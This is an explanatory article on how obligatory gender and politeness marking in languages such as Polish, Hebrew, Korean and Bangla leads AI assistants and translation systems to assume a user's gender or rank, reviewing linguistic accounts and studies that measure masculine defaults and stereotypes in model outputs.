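# How grammar makes AI assistants assume a user's gender and rank

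## What grammar obliges a speaker to say about people

AI assistants write in dozens of languages, which differ in how much a speaker has to disclose about people. In English, one can write "you were right" to anybody. In Polish, one has to know whether the person addressed is a man or a woman, because the verb takes a different ending for each. In Korean, the person's gender makes no difference, but the sentence has to end in a form that suits a superior, a stranger or an intimate. An assistant often knows neither the user's gender nor their standing, but still has to produce a complete sentence.

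Obligatory marking is information that a language's grammar requires a sentence to include, whether or not the speaker wants to give it. Much of it, such as tense, has nothing to do with people. The kinds that cause trouble for assistants are gender and politeness. Politeness here loosely means the rank of the people involved and the closeness between them.

### What a language must convey

The classic account is the linguist Roman Jakobson's 1959 essay *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation*. He held that any language can express any piece of knowledge, if necessary by borrowing a word or using a roundabout phrase. The young literary language of the Chukchi, in northeastern Siberia, for example, used "hammering heart" for "watch". In his view, languages differ much more in what they "must convey" than in what they "may convey". Jakobson credits the anthropologist Franz Boas with the underlying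 observation that a language's grammar, unlike its vocabulary, determines which aspects of an experience every speaker has to express.

His example is the English sentence "I hired a worker". A Russian translator needs two facts that the English leaves out: whether the hiring was complete, which decides between the verbs *nanyal* and *nanimal*, and whether the worker was a man or a woman, which decides between *rabotnika* and *rabotnitsu*. Russian grammar, in turn, does not mark the difference between "hired" and "have hired", or between "a worker" and "the worker". If the isolated sentence is translated back and forth a few times, little of the original may survive, though richer context reduces the loss.

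Jakobson does not mention that the English sentence also leaves out the speaker's gender. Russian past-tense verbs match the gender of their subject, and both verbs he prints are masculine, so his Russian version makes the speaker a man. A woman who had hired the worker would say *nanyala*.

Translators can add information more easily than they can leave it out. Where a language lacks a grammatical category, an extra word can supply the meaning, as when English uses "two brothers" for the special Old Russian form for two people. But to translate "She has brothers" into a language with separate forms for two and for more than two, Jakobson notes, the translator must either pick one or write the clumsy "She has either two or more than two brothers". The translator could ask for the missing detail, but anyone saying the sentence about the worker in Russian must specify the worker's sex, and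 an English speaker may find a question about that irrelevant or indiscreet.

### Four people in a reply

An assistant may have to mark any of four people, and it has different information about each.

The most obvious person an assistant speaks about is the user it is addressing, as in "you were right". The user can also be the "I" of a text that the assistant drafts for them, such as a job application. In French, a man writes *je suis convaincu* ("I am convinced") and a woman writes *je suis convaincue*. The assistant also speaks about itself. When it admits a mistake in Polish, it writes *pomyliłem się* (masculine) or *pomyliłam się* (feminine). It has no sex, but the ordinary past tense gives it only these two forms for "I". Finally, it speaks about third persons, such as Jakobson's worker, the user's doctor or a character in a story. English marks gender here too, in "he" and "she".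 Bangla, the language of Bangladesh and the Indian state of West Bengal, does not, but its speakers have to choose between the ordinary pronoun *se* and the respectful *tini* for an absent person.

The same sentence can refer to different people depending on who is speaking to whom. If an assistant tells a user "You were right, and I am glad you asked", "you" is the user and "I" is the assistant. If the user asks for that sentence as a message to a colleague, "I" is the user and "you" is the colleague, who has never written to the assistant. A setting that records how to address the user would show which forms to use for "you" in the reply and "I" in the message, but not which to use for the assistant or the colleague.

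### Where gender shows

Grammatical gender sorts nouns into classes that other words must match, which is called agreement. For objects, the classes are largely arbitrary. In Russian, the word for knife is masculine and the word for fork is feminine. These classes can still affect how people imagine things. Jakobson reports a 1915 Moscow test in which Russians personified Monday as male and Wednesday as female, without realising that they were following the gender of the nouns, although he gives no figures. For people, the class usually follows the person's gender, but there are exceptions. Levon, in *Gender, prescriptivism, and language change*, borrows a French example in which the adjective describing a worried Louis XIV is feminine, *inquiète*, because it agrees with the feminine noun in *sa majesté*, "his majesty".

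In French and Spanish, the gender marking that matters most in conversation is on adjectives and participles. A Spanish speaker asking a friend "Are you sure?" says *¿Estás seguro?* to a man and *¿Estás segura?* to a woman. The verb *estás* is the same for both, so a sentence without an adjective or participle often doesn't show the person's gender.

Hebrew and Arabic mark gender on "you" and on its verb. Arabic has *anta* for a man and *anti* for a woman. According to Levon, nearly every class of word in Hebrew always or very often shows gender, including prepositions and numerals. The exceptions are "I" and "we", *ani* and *anakhnu*, which men and women share. A Hebrew speaker can therefore say "I" without revealing their gender, though the next word may reveal it.

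In Polish and Russian, past-tense verbs agree with the subject in gender. The familiar Russian for "you were right" is *ty byl prav* to a man and *ty byla prava* to a woman. Polite address removes this distinction in Russian but extends it in Polish. The polite Russian "you", *vy*, takes plural forms, which don't mark gender, so *vy byli pravy* can be said to anyone. Polite Polish uses *pan* for a man and *pani* for a woman, words that once meant "lord" and "lady", so a formal speaker has to mark gender even in the present tense, where the familiar *masz rację* ("you are right") does not.

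Hindi verbs mark gender in many forms, including the present tense. "I can help" ends in *sakta hoon* for a masculine speaker and *sakti hoon* for a feminine one, which is awkward for an assistant that offers help many times a day. The verb in "you were right" also shows the addressee's gender, but the verb in "you asked" does not, because it does not agree with the person who asked.

Siewierska, in *Gender Distinctions in Independent Personal Pronouns*, surveyed 378 languages and found no gender in the pronouns of 254. Most of the others mark it only in the third person, as English does. Only 20 languages mark it in a word for "I", "we" or "you", among them Hausa in West Africa. She notes that many Semitic languages, the family that includes Hebrew and Arabic, mark it in the singular "you". The figure of 20 is a poor guide to how often grammar makes an assistant assume a user's gender, because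 the survey covers only free-standing pronouns and not gender marked elsewhere, as in French adjectives, Polish past-tense verbs and Hindi verbs.

Gender marking is also somewhat less obligatory in spoken Hebrew than in the standard language. In standard Hebrew, "Ora and Liat want to eat" takes the feminine plural verb *rotsot* when both are women, but many Israelis reportedly use the masculine *rotsim*. Levon, drawing on 50 hours of interviews with 36 Hebrew speakers, argues that some parts of the grammar have already lost the gender distinction, and that feminine forms appear there because of outside pressure, largely political. According to Pealim, an online dictionary of Hebrew verb forms, modern speakers generally use the masculine plural for "you will be right" even to a group of women. It has no such note for the singular, the form an assistant needs when addressing one user.

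### Where politeness shows

A language can lack grammatical gender altogether and still make its speakers mark rank. Bangla and Korean both do.

The simplest system is the T–V distinction, a choice between a familiar and a polite word for "you", named after the Latin *tu* and *vos*. French has *tu* and *vous*, German *du* and *Sie*. A German speaker can use the polite form without indicating anyone's gender, as in *Sie hatten recht, und ich freue mich, dass Sie gefragt haben* ("You were right, and I am glad you asked").

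Bangla has three words for "you": *tui* for very close friends, subordinates or insults, *tumi* for ordinary familiarity, and *apni* for respect. The verb changes with the pronoun, so dropping the pronoun does not hide the choice. Hindi also has three, *tu*, *tum* and *aap*, and it marks gender as well.

Korean speakers make the choice at the end of the sentence, where the verb ending marks their relationship to the addressee. These sets of endings are called speech levels. Korean grammars traditionally list seven, though some now survive mainly in historical drama, religious texts or dialect. A separate honorific inside the verb marks respect for the person the sentence is about, who may not be the addressee. A speaker who says *halmeoniga mureobosyeosseo*, "Grandmother asked", honours the grandmother and addresses the listener as an intimate. Speakers of polite Korean mostly leave out the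 word "you".

Speakers of several other Asian languages also avoid "you" in polite address and use a title or a family word instead. Helmbrecht's *Politeness Distinctions in Pronouns* gives the example of Vietnamese, whose speakers often use *anh*, "elder brother", or *ông*, "grandfather", as if they were pronouns. Vietnamese has no grammatical gender, but a speaker choosing between those nouns and their female counterparts has to judge the other person's sex and relative age.

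Helmbrecht compared second-person pronouns in 207 languages. In 136 of them the pronouns make no politeness distinction, 49 have two degrees, 15 have more than two, and in 7 speakers mainly avoid the pronoun. Because his sample leans towards Europe and Asia, where such distinctions cluster, he also used a more representative subset, in which around three quarters of the languages have none. Counting speakers instead of languages would give quite a different result, since Hindi, Bangla, Spanish, French and Russian all have the distinction. Having the distinction also doesn't determine when speakers use each form, which varies even between neighbouring countries. A French son-in-law goes on saying *vous* to his wife's mother, while a German one says *du*.

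### One sentence in six languages

The table shows translations of "You were right, and I am glad you asked", addressed to one person. Where a slash separates two words, the masculine form comes first. The Hebrew, Bangla and Korean are written in Latin letters.

| Language | The sentence | What the speaker has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| English | You were right, and I am glad you asked. | Nothing about either person |
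| French | Familiar: *Tu avais raison, et je suis content/contente que tu aies posé la question.* Polite: *Vous aviez raison, et je suis content/contente que vous ayez posé la question.* | Familiar or polite; the speaker's gender |
| Hebrew | *Tzadakta/tzadakt, ve-ani sameakh/s'mekha she-sha'alta/she-sha'alt.* | The speaker's gender; when spoken aloud, the addressee's gender as well |
| Polish | Familiar: *Miałeś/miałaś rację i cieszę się, że zapytałeś/zapytałaś.* Polite: *Miał pan/miała pani rację i cieszę się, że pan zapytał/pani zapytała.* | Familiar or polite; the addressee's gender |
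| Bangla | Very familiar: *Tui thik bolechhili, ar tui jiggesh korechhish bole ami khushi.* Familiar: *Tumi thik bolechhile, ar tumi jiggesh korechho bole ami khushi.* Polite: *Apni thik bolechhilen, ar apni jiggesh korechhen bole ami khushi.* | Which of three degrees of familiarity or respect |
| Korean | Intimate: *Ne mari majatgo, mureobwa jwoseo gippeo.* Polite: *Malsseumi majatgo, mureobwa jusyeoseo gippeoyo.* Formal: *Malsseumi majatgo, mureobwa jusyeoseo gippeumnida.* | The speech level; whether to honour the person who asked |

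In French, "I am glad you asked" marks the gender of the speaker but not of the person who asked. Polish does the reverse, because *cieszę się*, "I am glad", is the same for every speaker, while the verb for "asked" shows the gender of the person who asked. An assistant replying in French therefore has to assign a gender to itself, and in Polish it has to assign one to the user. In Hebrew it may have to do both.

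Much of this depends on word choice. If the Polish speaker had said *jestem zadowolony* or *zadowolona*, "I am pleased", the speaker's gender would have shown too. If the French speaker had said *je me réjouis*, roughly "I rejoice", it would not have shown. Gender marking is obligatory once a speaker chooses a construction that requires it, but the speaker can often choose a different one.

The Hebrew row depends on whether the sentence is written or spoken. Pealim gives *tzadakta* for "you were right" to a man and *tzadakt* to a woman. Both are spelled צדקת and differ only in vowel signs, which everyday Hebrew writing omits. The same is true of *sha'alta* and *sha'alt*, "you asked". The written sentence therefore leaves the user's gender open, and a reader will supply the right vowels unprompted, but a voice assistant reading it aloud has to pronounce one form or the other. Writing does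 show the speaker's gender in "glad", because the feminine form, which Wiktionary transcribes *s'mekha*, has an extra letter. It also shows the user's gender in the present tense, where "you are right" is *tzodek* to a man and *tzodeket* to a woman.

Neither Bangla nor Korean grammar requires speakers to mark gender. The Bangla adjective *khushi*, "glad", never changes form. Korean speakers do signal their relationship to the listener, several times in one short sentence. The intimate version has *ne mal*, "your words", while the polite ones use the respectful noun *malsseum* without "your". The word *jusyeoseo* contains an honorific, and the last syllables of the sentence mark the speech level. A writer who changed only the ending, from *gippeo* to *gippeoyo*, would address the listener as a close friend at the start of the sentence and as a stranger at the end.

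### What a writer can do without the information

A writer who does not know which form fits the person addressed can guess from clues about that person, such as a first name or the subject of the conversation. The writer can also use a default form, the one used whenever nothing in the context settles the choice. A reader often cannot tell a guess from a default, since a single *tzadakta* could be either.

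A writer can also avoid marking gender through neutral rewording, which means phrasing a sentence so that no word in it shows the person's gender. The French *je me réjouis* ("I am delighted"), for example, is the same for a man or a woman. Rewording can avoid marking rank too. *C'était juste, et merci pour la question* ("That was right, and thanks for the question") contains neither *tu* nor *vous*. Avoiding rank is harder in Korean, because every full sentence has to end in some speech level.

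A writer can show several forms and let the reader choose, either by giving two complete versions or by combining both in one word, as in the French *content(e)*. *Hebrew is changing to become compatible with gender justice* (Janner-Klausner, 2022) describes Hebrew writers who put a full stop between the masculine form and the feminine ending.

The writer can ask the person concerned, or a user who knows them, before choosing a form. Or the software can apply a preference that the user set earlier and that carries over to new conversations. If the preference is for the grammatical gender in which software should address the user, it is called a term of address.

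## How a model chooses a gender that the text leaves open

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, given the text so far, and the software then selects one. Where grammar requires a gender, the masculine and feminine forms are two of the candidates. The model has no separate procedures for guessing a person's gender and for falling back on a default form.

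### Two factors in one probability

Suppose a model has to translate "The doctor finished the work" into Russian. The verb will be *zakonchil* (masculine) or *zakonchila* (feminine), and the English gives no hint which. The probability of either form breaks down like this:

P(form) = Σ P(gender | context) × P(form | gender, context)

The vertical bar means "given", and the Σ means to add up the products for every gender the doctor could have. In each product, the first factor is how likely the doctor is to have that gender, judging by the text so far. The second is how likely a writer is to use this form for a doctor of that gender.

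In Russian, the second factor is more complicated than masculine forms for men and feminine forms for women. Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025) that Russians call a woman doctor *vrach*, a masculine noun, because the feminine *vrachikha* sounds rude. The words around *vrach* may then be feminine, or masculine throughout.

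Suppose the context makes a doctor equally likely to be a man or a woman, and that writers always use *zakonchil* for a man but also use it for a woman one time in five. The probability of *zakonchil* is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and that of *zakonchila* is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The model therefore favours the masculine form 60/40, even though a man and a woman are equally likely.

Another model could produce the same 60/40 split if its training text had linked doctors with men at a rate of 0.6 and it always matched the verb to the person's gender. The first model's leaning comes from a convention of Russian grammar, while the second's comes from an association between doctors and men. A real model produces one number per candidate, without computing the two factors separately. The sum is a way for an outside observer to analyze that number.

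If the English had continued "and she went home", the first factor should shift almost entirely to "woman", giving *zakonchila* a probability of about 0.8. The possibility that the doctor is non-binary adds a third term to the sum, but Russian has no established past-tense form for a person who is neither a man nor a woman, so that term's probability goes to the same two verbs.

### From 60/40 to 100/0

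The software still has to pick a form. The simplest rule is to always pick the most likely one, so a thousand requests for this translation would all produce *zakonchil*. Somebody reading the results could not tell whether the model gave that form a probability of 51% or 99%.

Chat assistants usually draw at random instead, and a setting called temperature controls how closely the draw follows the probabilities. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1, the probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to 69% and 31%. At T = 0.2 the split is 88 to 12, and as T approaches zero it approaches 100 to 0. Developers often choose low temperatures for consistency, and researchers often choose them for reproducibility, but these settings make a mild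 preference for one gender look like a fixed rule.

Later words then have to agree with the gender the model chose first. In the Russian for "The doctor finished the work and went home", the second verb is *ushyol* for a man and *ushla* for a woman. The two verbs nearly always match in gender, because the first is part of the context for the second, and *ushyol* after the feminine *zakonchila* ("finished") would read as a mistake. If the model chose each verb's gender independently at 60/40, they would match only 52% of the time. In Spanish the model often chooses even earlier, because the article *el* or *la* comes before the word for "doctor".

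A machine translation can give the same person two genders in one sentence. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) includes an example from Google Translate. The English sentence uses "she" for a baker who "always messes up the kitchen". The Spanish translation uses *el panadero*, a male baker, and a few words later *ella*, "she".

An assistant's first choice of gender can persist through a conversation, because its earlier replies are part of the context for the next one. Once it has written *miałeś rację* ("you were right", to a man) to a Polish user, that masculine verb makes further masculine verbs more likely, even though the user hasn't stated their gender.

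### Where the leaning comes from

Masculine forms start with an advantage. They occur more often in the training text, partly because many languages use them for mixed groups and people whose gender is unknown, and they often split into fewer of the word pieces that models read and write. Stereotypes also affect the choice. They tie particular occupations and traits to one gender, so they can favor either masculine or feminine forms.

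In *EuroGEST*, Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues (2025) found a way to separate the two. They started with 3,565 English sentences that other researchers had written to express 16 common stereotypes, such as that women are emotional or that men are leaders. The sentences are neutral in English but can show the speaker's gender in other languages: "I am emotional" is *Som emotívny* for a man in Slovak and *Som emotívna* for a woman. They used machine translation and filtering to produce about 71,000 items in 30 European languages, including English. For each item, they compared the average log-probability that a model gives to the masculine and feminine versions, and converted the difference into a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no preference and higher scores mean a preference for the masculine.

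Averaging the scores over seven masculine and seven feminine stereotypes gives a rough default masculine rate for each model and language. The difference between a stereotype's score and this default is the effect of the stereotype. If the default rate is 0.6 and sentences expressing "women are neat" score 0.45, the model leans 0.15 towards the feminine on neatness, even though 0.45 alone looks nearly neutral.

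The team tested 24 open-weight models from six families, including Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and EuroLLM. Thirteen of the 16 stereotypes appeared consistently. The strongest were that women are beautiful, empathetic and neat, and that men are leaders, strong, tough and professional. The three that did not appear were that women are weak, that men are providers and that men are sexual.

Larger models had stronger stereotypes in every model family. The clearest comparison covers five sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). Rowe and colleagues find this unsurprising because a stereotype is a pattern in text, and more capable models are better at picking up patterns. Stereotype scores were generally higher in the languages that a model officially supports. Further training to follow instructions did not reliably reduce stereotypes, and some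 instruction-trained versions had stronger ones than the raw models they came from.

These results are limited evidence of how a model chooses gender in a Polish or Hebrew reply. Only about a fifth of the items mark gender inside the sentence. The rest are neutral sentences with "he said" or "she said" added, so they measure an association more than a choice of grammatical form. The largest model tested was also small compared with the assistants most people use.

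Much larger models make similar associations, at least in English, though they don't all err in the same direction. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, tested ten models between May and July 2026. They showed each model 40 childlike phrases, such as "My favorit toy is my doll Molly!", and asked for a possible writer's name, age and gender. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 followed the stereotype about nine times in ten for both feminine and masculine phrases. Gemini 3.1 Pro fairly often attributed feminine phrases to boys but almost never attributed masculine phrases to girls, while Mistral Small 4 attributed masculine phrases to girls more often than feminine phrases to boys.

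### What translation tests have found

Translation makes the choice easy to study because the researcher controls what the source text discloses. Stanovsky and colleagues introduced the standard method in 2019 with a test called WinoMT. It has 3,888 English sentences, each with two people in named roles and a pronoun, such as "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation". A program translates the sentence, finds the word for the doctor in the translation and identifies its grammatical gender. Native speakers who checked samples agreed with the program 87% of the time on average, and with each other 90% of the time.

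In all but 240 of those sentences, the pronoun shows the gender, so a wrong form is an error. The 2019 systems made many of these errors. Google Translate got the gender right in 53.1% of cases in Spanish and 37.7% in Russian, and the best result for any system was Microsoft Translator's 74.1% in German. Every system did better when the role fitted the stereotype. In Spanish, Google's score on a standard accuracy measure (F1, out of 100) was 21 points higher for cases like a female nurse than for cases like a male receptionist. Amazon's gap in Hebrew was 47 points.

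In a further experiment, the researchers put "pretty" before every woman's role and "handsome" before every man's. The pronoun already showed each person's gender, yet the adjectives raised Google's accuracy by about ten points in Spanish and eleven in Russian. These systems had not been using the pronoun reliably, and the stereotype attached to the adjective partly offset the one attached to the role.

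Later researchers have varied the source language. *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (2025) applies the method to translation from German, in which the noun usually shows a doctor's gender. It gives an example in which Google Translate still translated a female doctor as male.

When a sentence leaves the gender open, neither form is wrong, so Staliūnaitė and colleagues propose measuring the model's uncertainty instead. They took WinoMT sentences in three versions, with "he", "she" and "they", drew 128 translations of each, and measured how much the gender varied. In their view, a good model should be nearly certain of the gender after "she" and evenly split after "they". In the two older translation systems they tested, OPUS-MT and M2M100, the gender tended to vary too much when the sentence made it clear and too little when it was open. Systems that were accurate on clear sentences did not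 necessarily show the right uncertainty on open ones, so good WinoMT results are weak evidence of how a system handles sentences that leave the gender open.

For *GENDEROUS*, Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems (2025) wrote 510 English sentences with no clue to anyone's gender, like "The assistant finished the work". They used 30 occupations, of which ten are held mostly by women in the United States, ten mostly by men, and ten fall in between. Most of the sentences put an adjective such as "clever" or "shy" before the occupation. DeepL and Google Translate translated the sentences into Greek, German, Spanish and Dutch in February 2025, and GPT-4o and the smaller EuroLLM 9B did the same in March. The researchers labelled the results by hand.

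Across Greek, German and Spanish, the share of masculine translations was 66% for EuroLLM, 70% for DeepL, 71% for Google Translate and 77% for GPT-4o. EuroLLM's lower figure partly reflects its many faulty translations. GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, chose the masculine more often than the dedicated translation services did. Occupations in the middle group came out masculine around nine times in ten, about as often as the male-dominated ones. This is roughly what one would expect if the software turns a modest leaning into a near-certainty. The adjective in front of the occupation made a difference only for occupations that mostly women hold, where "pleasant" and "shy" lowered the chance of a masculine form.

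Dutch was the exception, with 60% to 75% of translations labelled neutral. Most Dutch occupation names have no feminine form in ordinary use, and the authors counted a noun as neutral if the main Dutch dictionary lists it for all genders. When they had GPT-4o label the same translations, it labelled most of them masculine. Part of the difference between Dutch and its neighbours therefore comes from how the authors classified nouns.

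Thirty of the sentences had "their" ("The assistant finished their work"), which could refer to a non-binary person. The authors wanted neutral translations here and got almost none in Greek, German or Spanish. The dedicated services sometimes read "their" as a plural and translated one firefighter as several. In Dutch, the pronoun made the translations less neutral, because the systems often replaced it with "his" or "her" where the original sentence had needed no pronoun.

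GPT-4o could produce the other forms when asked. When the researchers requested every possible gender version of a sentence, it gave two to four translations per sentence on average, and in Greek 50% of them were feminine and 47% masculine. EuroLLM mostly failed at this task. In *Gender Resolution in Google Translate and ChatGPT*, Oprea (2025) reports a similar pattern for 175 constructed sentences translated into five languages. ChatGPT offered alternatives more often than Google Translate, but its first answers favoured the masculine to a similar degree.

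English pronouns mark gender, so English is not an ideal source language for such tests. Basque has no grammatical gender, even in its pronouns. In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) adapted WinoMT into WinoMTeus, a set of 1,827 Basque sentences. They had 15 systems translate the sentences into Spanish, and 14 of those systems also translate them into French. They compared the gender of each occupation in the translations with employment figures from the Basque Country for July 2025.

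The match was moderate at best. On a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none, GPT-5 reached 0.49 in Spanish, Google Translate 0.39 and Claude Sonnet 4 only 0.19. A correlation shows whether occupations come out in the right order, from most to least feminine, but not whether a system uses masculine forms too often, and these systems used them far too often. Women hold 96.5% of housekeeping jobs in the Basque figures, but the systems together wrote the masculine form for housekeepers more than twenty times as often as the men's 3.5% share would predict. They also overused the masculine for tailors, receptionists, cashiers and hairdressers, who are mostly women there too. Only "nurse" leaned consistently to the feminine, and by a small margin. The researchers ran several of the models at temperature zero, which will have exaggerated any leaning.

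Counting masculine forms can also mislead, as *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* points out for Icelandic. An earlier study had found 381 of 394 Icelandic occupation terms to be masculine, but the masculine noun is correct for a person of any gender.

*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) criticises a benchmark that required a feminine counterpart for every noun, and some of those counterparts were invented words. In the formula, the second factor for an Icelandic masculine noun is close to 1 for both women and men, so we can infer almost nothing about the first factor from the noun. Spanish *el recepcionista* is more informative because *la recepcionista* is equally ordinary.

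The newest systems in any of these translation tests date from 2025, so the tests don't show whether models from late 2026 still tend to choose the same genders.

### Models that answer one way and write another

A model can give a sensible answer about who usually does a job, then write characters who don't match that answer. For *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States about 22 occupations and household tasks, asking who most often does each one in their country. They put the same questions to eight models, the newest being GPT-5.1. Then, without mentioning gender, they asked the models to write scripts and other media featuring, for example, an Indian person who works as a cook, and recorded the main character's gender.

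When asked directly, the five general-purpose models gave answers close to the survey's, with an average correlation of 0.81. Their answers implied that men do 44% of the work across the 22 roles, but in the media they wrote, the share was 66%. For cooks, the male share rose from 16% in the direct answers to 79% in the media. The researchers calculated the 44% by converting answers like "most often men" into percentages, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but the media still skewed more male when they scored both tasks on the same coarse scale. Sharpening cannot explain the gap either, because a low temperature would push a role that leans female further towards women, and cooks moved towards men. The researchers point instead to film and television, which presumably shaped the text that models learned to imitate. Studies put the male share in film and television at about 75%.

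For Indian and Nigerian characters, the shift towards men was four to six times larger when the prompt was in Hindi or Yoruba than when it was in English, and for Kenyan characters it roughly doubled in Swahili. Hausa had no such effect. These results do not match the languages' grammar. Hindi and Hausa mark gender, while Yoruba and Swahili use one pronoun for "he" and "she", yet the shift grew in Hindi, Yoruba and Swahili but not in Hausa. Where grammar requires gender marking, a model has to choose a gender, but which one it chooses seems to depend more on its training text in that language. One of the eight models, the Swahili-focused UlizaLlama3, leaned towards women instead. Its developers had trained it on conversations dominated by pregnant women and new mothers.

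Instructions did not fix the problem. Telling the models to represent genders in a balanced way, or not to default to a male protagonist, made nearly all of them skew further towards women than the survey. GPT-5.1's correlation with the survey fell from 0.45 to −0.22 under the first instruction and to −0.09 under the second. Asking for realistic demographics avoided this skew but brought no reliable improvement.

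English-language stories can lean the other way, toward women. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers publish every stage of its training, write 9,600 short narratives about workers in 15 occupations, using prompts that did not state the workers' gender. Compared with US labour statistics, the model made the worker a woman too often in all but the most male-dominated jobs. Each stage of training after the initial one strengthened this tendency. By the last stage, the odds of a woman were 3.14 times those of the initial model, enough to turn a 40% chance into about 68%. The occupations still followed stereotypes, with secretaries at the female end of the range and carpenters at the male end. The researchers looked for a cause in the data from the first of these later stages,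 but words for women were only 7.7% more frequent there than words for men, too small a difference to explain the change.

The two studies used different models, roles and ways of detecting gender, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But together they make it risky to infer from English tests how an assistant will behave in Hindi, or to treat "male bias" as a fixed property of language models.

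### Whether a guess that matches real shares would be a fault

None of these systems reproduces the real gender make-up of occupations. Even if one used feminine forms for nurses and masculine forms for carpenters at the rates found in the workforce, people would disagree about whether that was wrong.

In *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Farkas and Németh (2020) studied how Google Translate turned the Hungarian pronoun *ő*, which covers both "he" and "she", into English. They think a translator is biased when it exaggerates the existing division of labour between men and women. They reject the standard some researchers use, an equal number of "he" and "she", because most occupations are not evenly split and a translator that departs from 50:50 may only be reflecting society. By their own standard, they found errors against both sexes, but many more against women. The translations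 were also closer to what Hungarians in a survey thought about occupations than to the actual statistics.

Their "optimal" translator uses "he" whenever most people in an occupation are men, so an occupation that is 60% male gets "he" every time. This again turns 60/40 into 100/0, which exaggerates the division of labour and so counts as bias under their own definition. Choosing the form at random in proportion to the real share would avoid this, but it would produce more wrong forms. The table compares the rules for 1,000 real doctors, 600 men and 400 women, whose gender the text does not show. It counts a masculine form for a woman as wrong, which is fair in Spanish and less so in Icelandic.

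| Rule | Men given a feminine form | Women given a masculine form | Wrong in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the likelier form | 0 of 600 | 400 of 400 | 400 |
| Random, in proportion (60/40) | 240 of 600 | 240 of 400 | 480 |
| Coin toss (50/50) | 300 of 600 | 200 of 400 | 500 |

Even with perfect statistics on doctors' gender, the most accurate rule does not treat men and women equally. If 60% of doctors are men, always choosing the masculine form makes the fewest mistakes, but every mistake misgenders a woman. Choosing each form in proportion to its share misgenders as many men as women, but an individual woman still has a 60% chance of being misgendered, compared with 40% for a man. Only a coin toss gives every doctor the same risk, and it makes the most mistakes.

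Comparisons between translations and real-world statistics are seldom perfect, because someone has to choose which country's statistics to use. Farkas and Németh compared their translations with both Hungarian and American figures. In the survey by Kazemi and colleagues, Americans strongly associated secretaries with women, while Indians associated them with men. A model translating a text about a secretary into Spanish usually has no information about which country the secretary is in.

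Others object to the target itself. *Translation and data ethics* (2026) describes a biased model as a mirror of a society's stereotypes, which can be harmful even when it is accurate. It quotes the philosopher Shannon Vallor, one of the researchers behind EuroGEST, as saying that AI already expresses our current values "all too well". Kazemi and colleagues argue that a model tuned to local patterns repeats even those that the population is trying to change, while one tuned to an even balance imposes its developers' values. They leave the choice to deployers, policymakers and the communities affected. Gadhia and colleagues compare models with labour statistics but also say that models need not match them. The mirror comparison does not fit the Basque results, where the systems presented a workforce of women as men.

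Staliūnaitė and colleagues argue that when a text does not specify gender, any single answer must rest on some bias, so a well-designed system should ask about it or offer several versions.

How a model should choose a gender depends partly on whether the text is about a real person. In fiction, it can defensibly match the real share of men and women in an occupation or deliberately depart from it, because an invented carpenter has no gender until the text assigns one. A user or a user's doctor does have a gender, and the assistant could probably learn it from the user instead of relying on the workforce share, which is weak evidence about one person. If nine in ten nurses are women, an assistant that uses the more likely form in Polish will address every male nurse as a woman until he corrects it.

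## What masculine default forms do to the people they cover

Translation systems use masculine forms far more often than the actual number of men justifies. This would matter little if readers took those forms as neutral, as they are taught to in school. Linguists call a masculine form that covers mixed groups or people of unknown gender a masculine generic. Psychologists have tested whether people understand it as neutral since at least the early 1980s.

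Most experiments on masculine default forms concern descriptions of groups, such as "the musicians" or "three politicians". An assistant writes such descriptions too, but it also addresses a single user, who may be a woman, in a form that normally means a man. Far fewer researchers have studied masculine address, and results about groups may not apply to it.

### Masculine words for groups

A masculine plural can mean "men" or "people". *Neutral is not fair enough*, a study of French, illustrates this with the sentence *J'ai trente-quatre étudiants en cours, dont seulement sept sont des étudiants*, literally "I have thirty-four students in my class, only seven of whom are students". The sentence makes sense only if the first *étudiants* means all the students and the second means only the men. The feminine *étudiantes* always means women.

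In *Generically intended, but specifically interpreted* (2008), Gygax, Gabriel and colleagues tested which meaning readers choose. Participants read a sentence about a group, such as "The social workers were walking through the station", and then decided whether a second sentence, which mentioned some of the women or some of the men in the group, was a possible continuation. By the rule taught in schools, the answer is always yes. Of the 36 nouns tested, people associate twelve with men (such as spies), twelve with women (such as beauticians) and twelve with neither (such as pedestrians). Participants read them in French, in German or in English, which has no grammatical gender for nouns.

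The English readers followed the stereotypes, accepting men more readily among spies and women more readily among beauticians. They showed no preference with the neutral nouns. The French and German readers accepted men more readily in all three groups of nouns, to about the same degree. *Some grammatical rules are more difficult than others* (Gygax, Gabriel and colleagues, 2009) reports estimates from an earlier questionnaire, in which German speakers put the share of men among beauticians at 11%. For nouns like this, the masculine ending influenced readers more than their beliefs about the job did.

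Readers have some reason to think of men when they see a masculine plural. A German writer who knew that all the beauticians were women would call them *Kosmetikerinnen*, so the masculine *Kosmetiker* suggests that at least one is a man or that the writer does not know their genders. But this does not justify rejecting a sentence that mentions women.

Such rejections were common in a simpler French test, which Gygax, Sato and colleagues (2021) summarise in *The masculine form in grammatically gendered languages and its multiple interpretations*. Participants saw a word such as "a sister" with a masculine plural such as *musiciens* and decided whether that person could belong to the group. They said yes for 95% of the male relatives but only 59% of the female ones. When the test also included feminine plurals such as *musiciennes*, acceptance of the female relatives fell to 48%, presumably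 because the contrast made *musiciens* look like a word for men. A masculine form may therefore seem less neutral in a text that uses feminine forms elsewhere.

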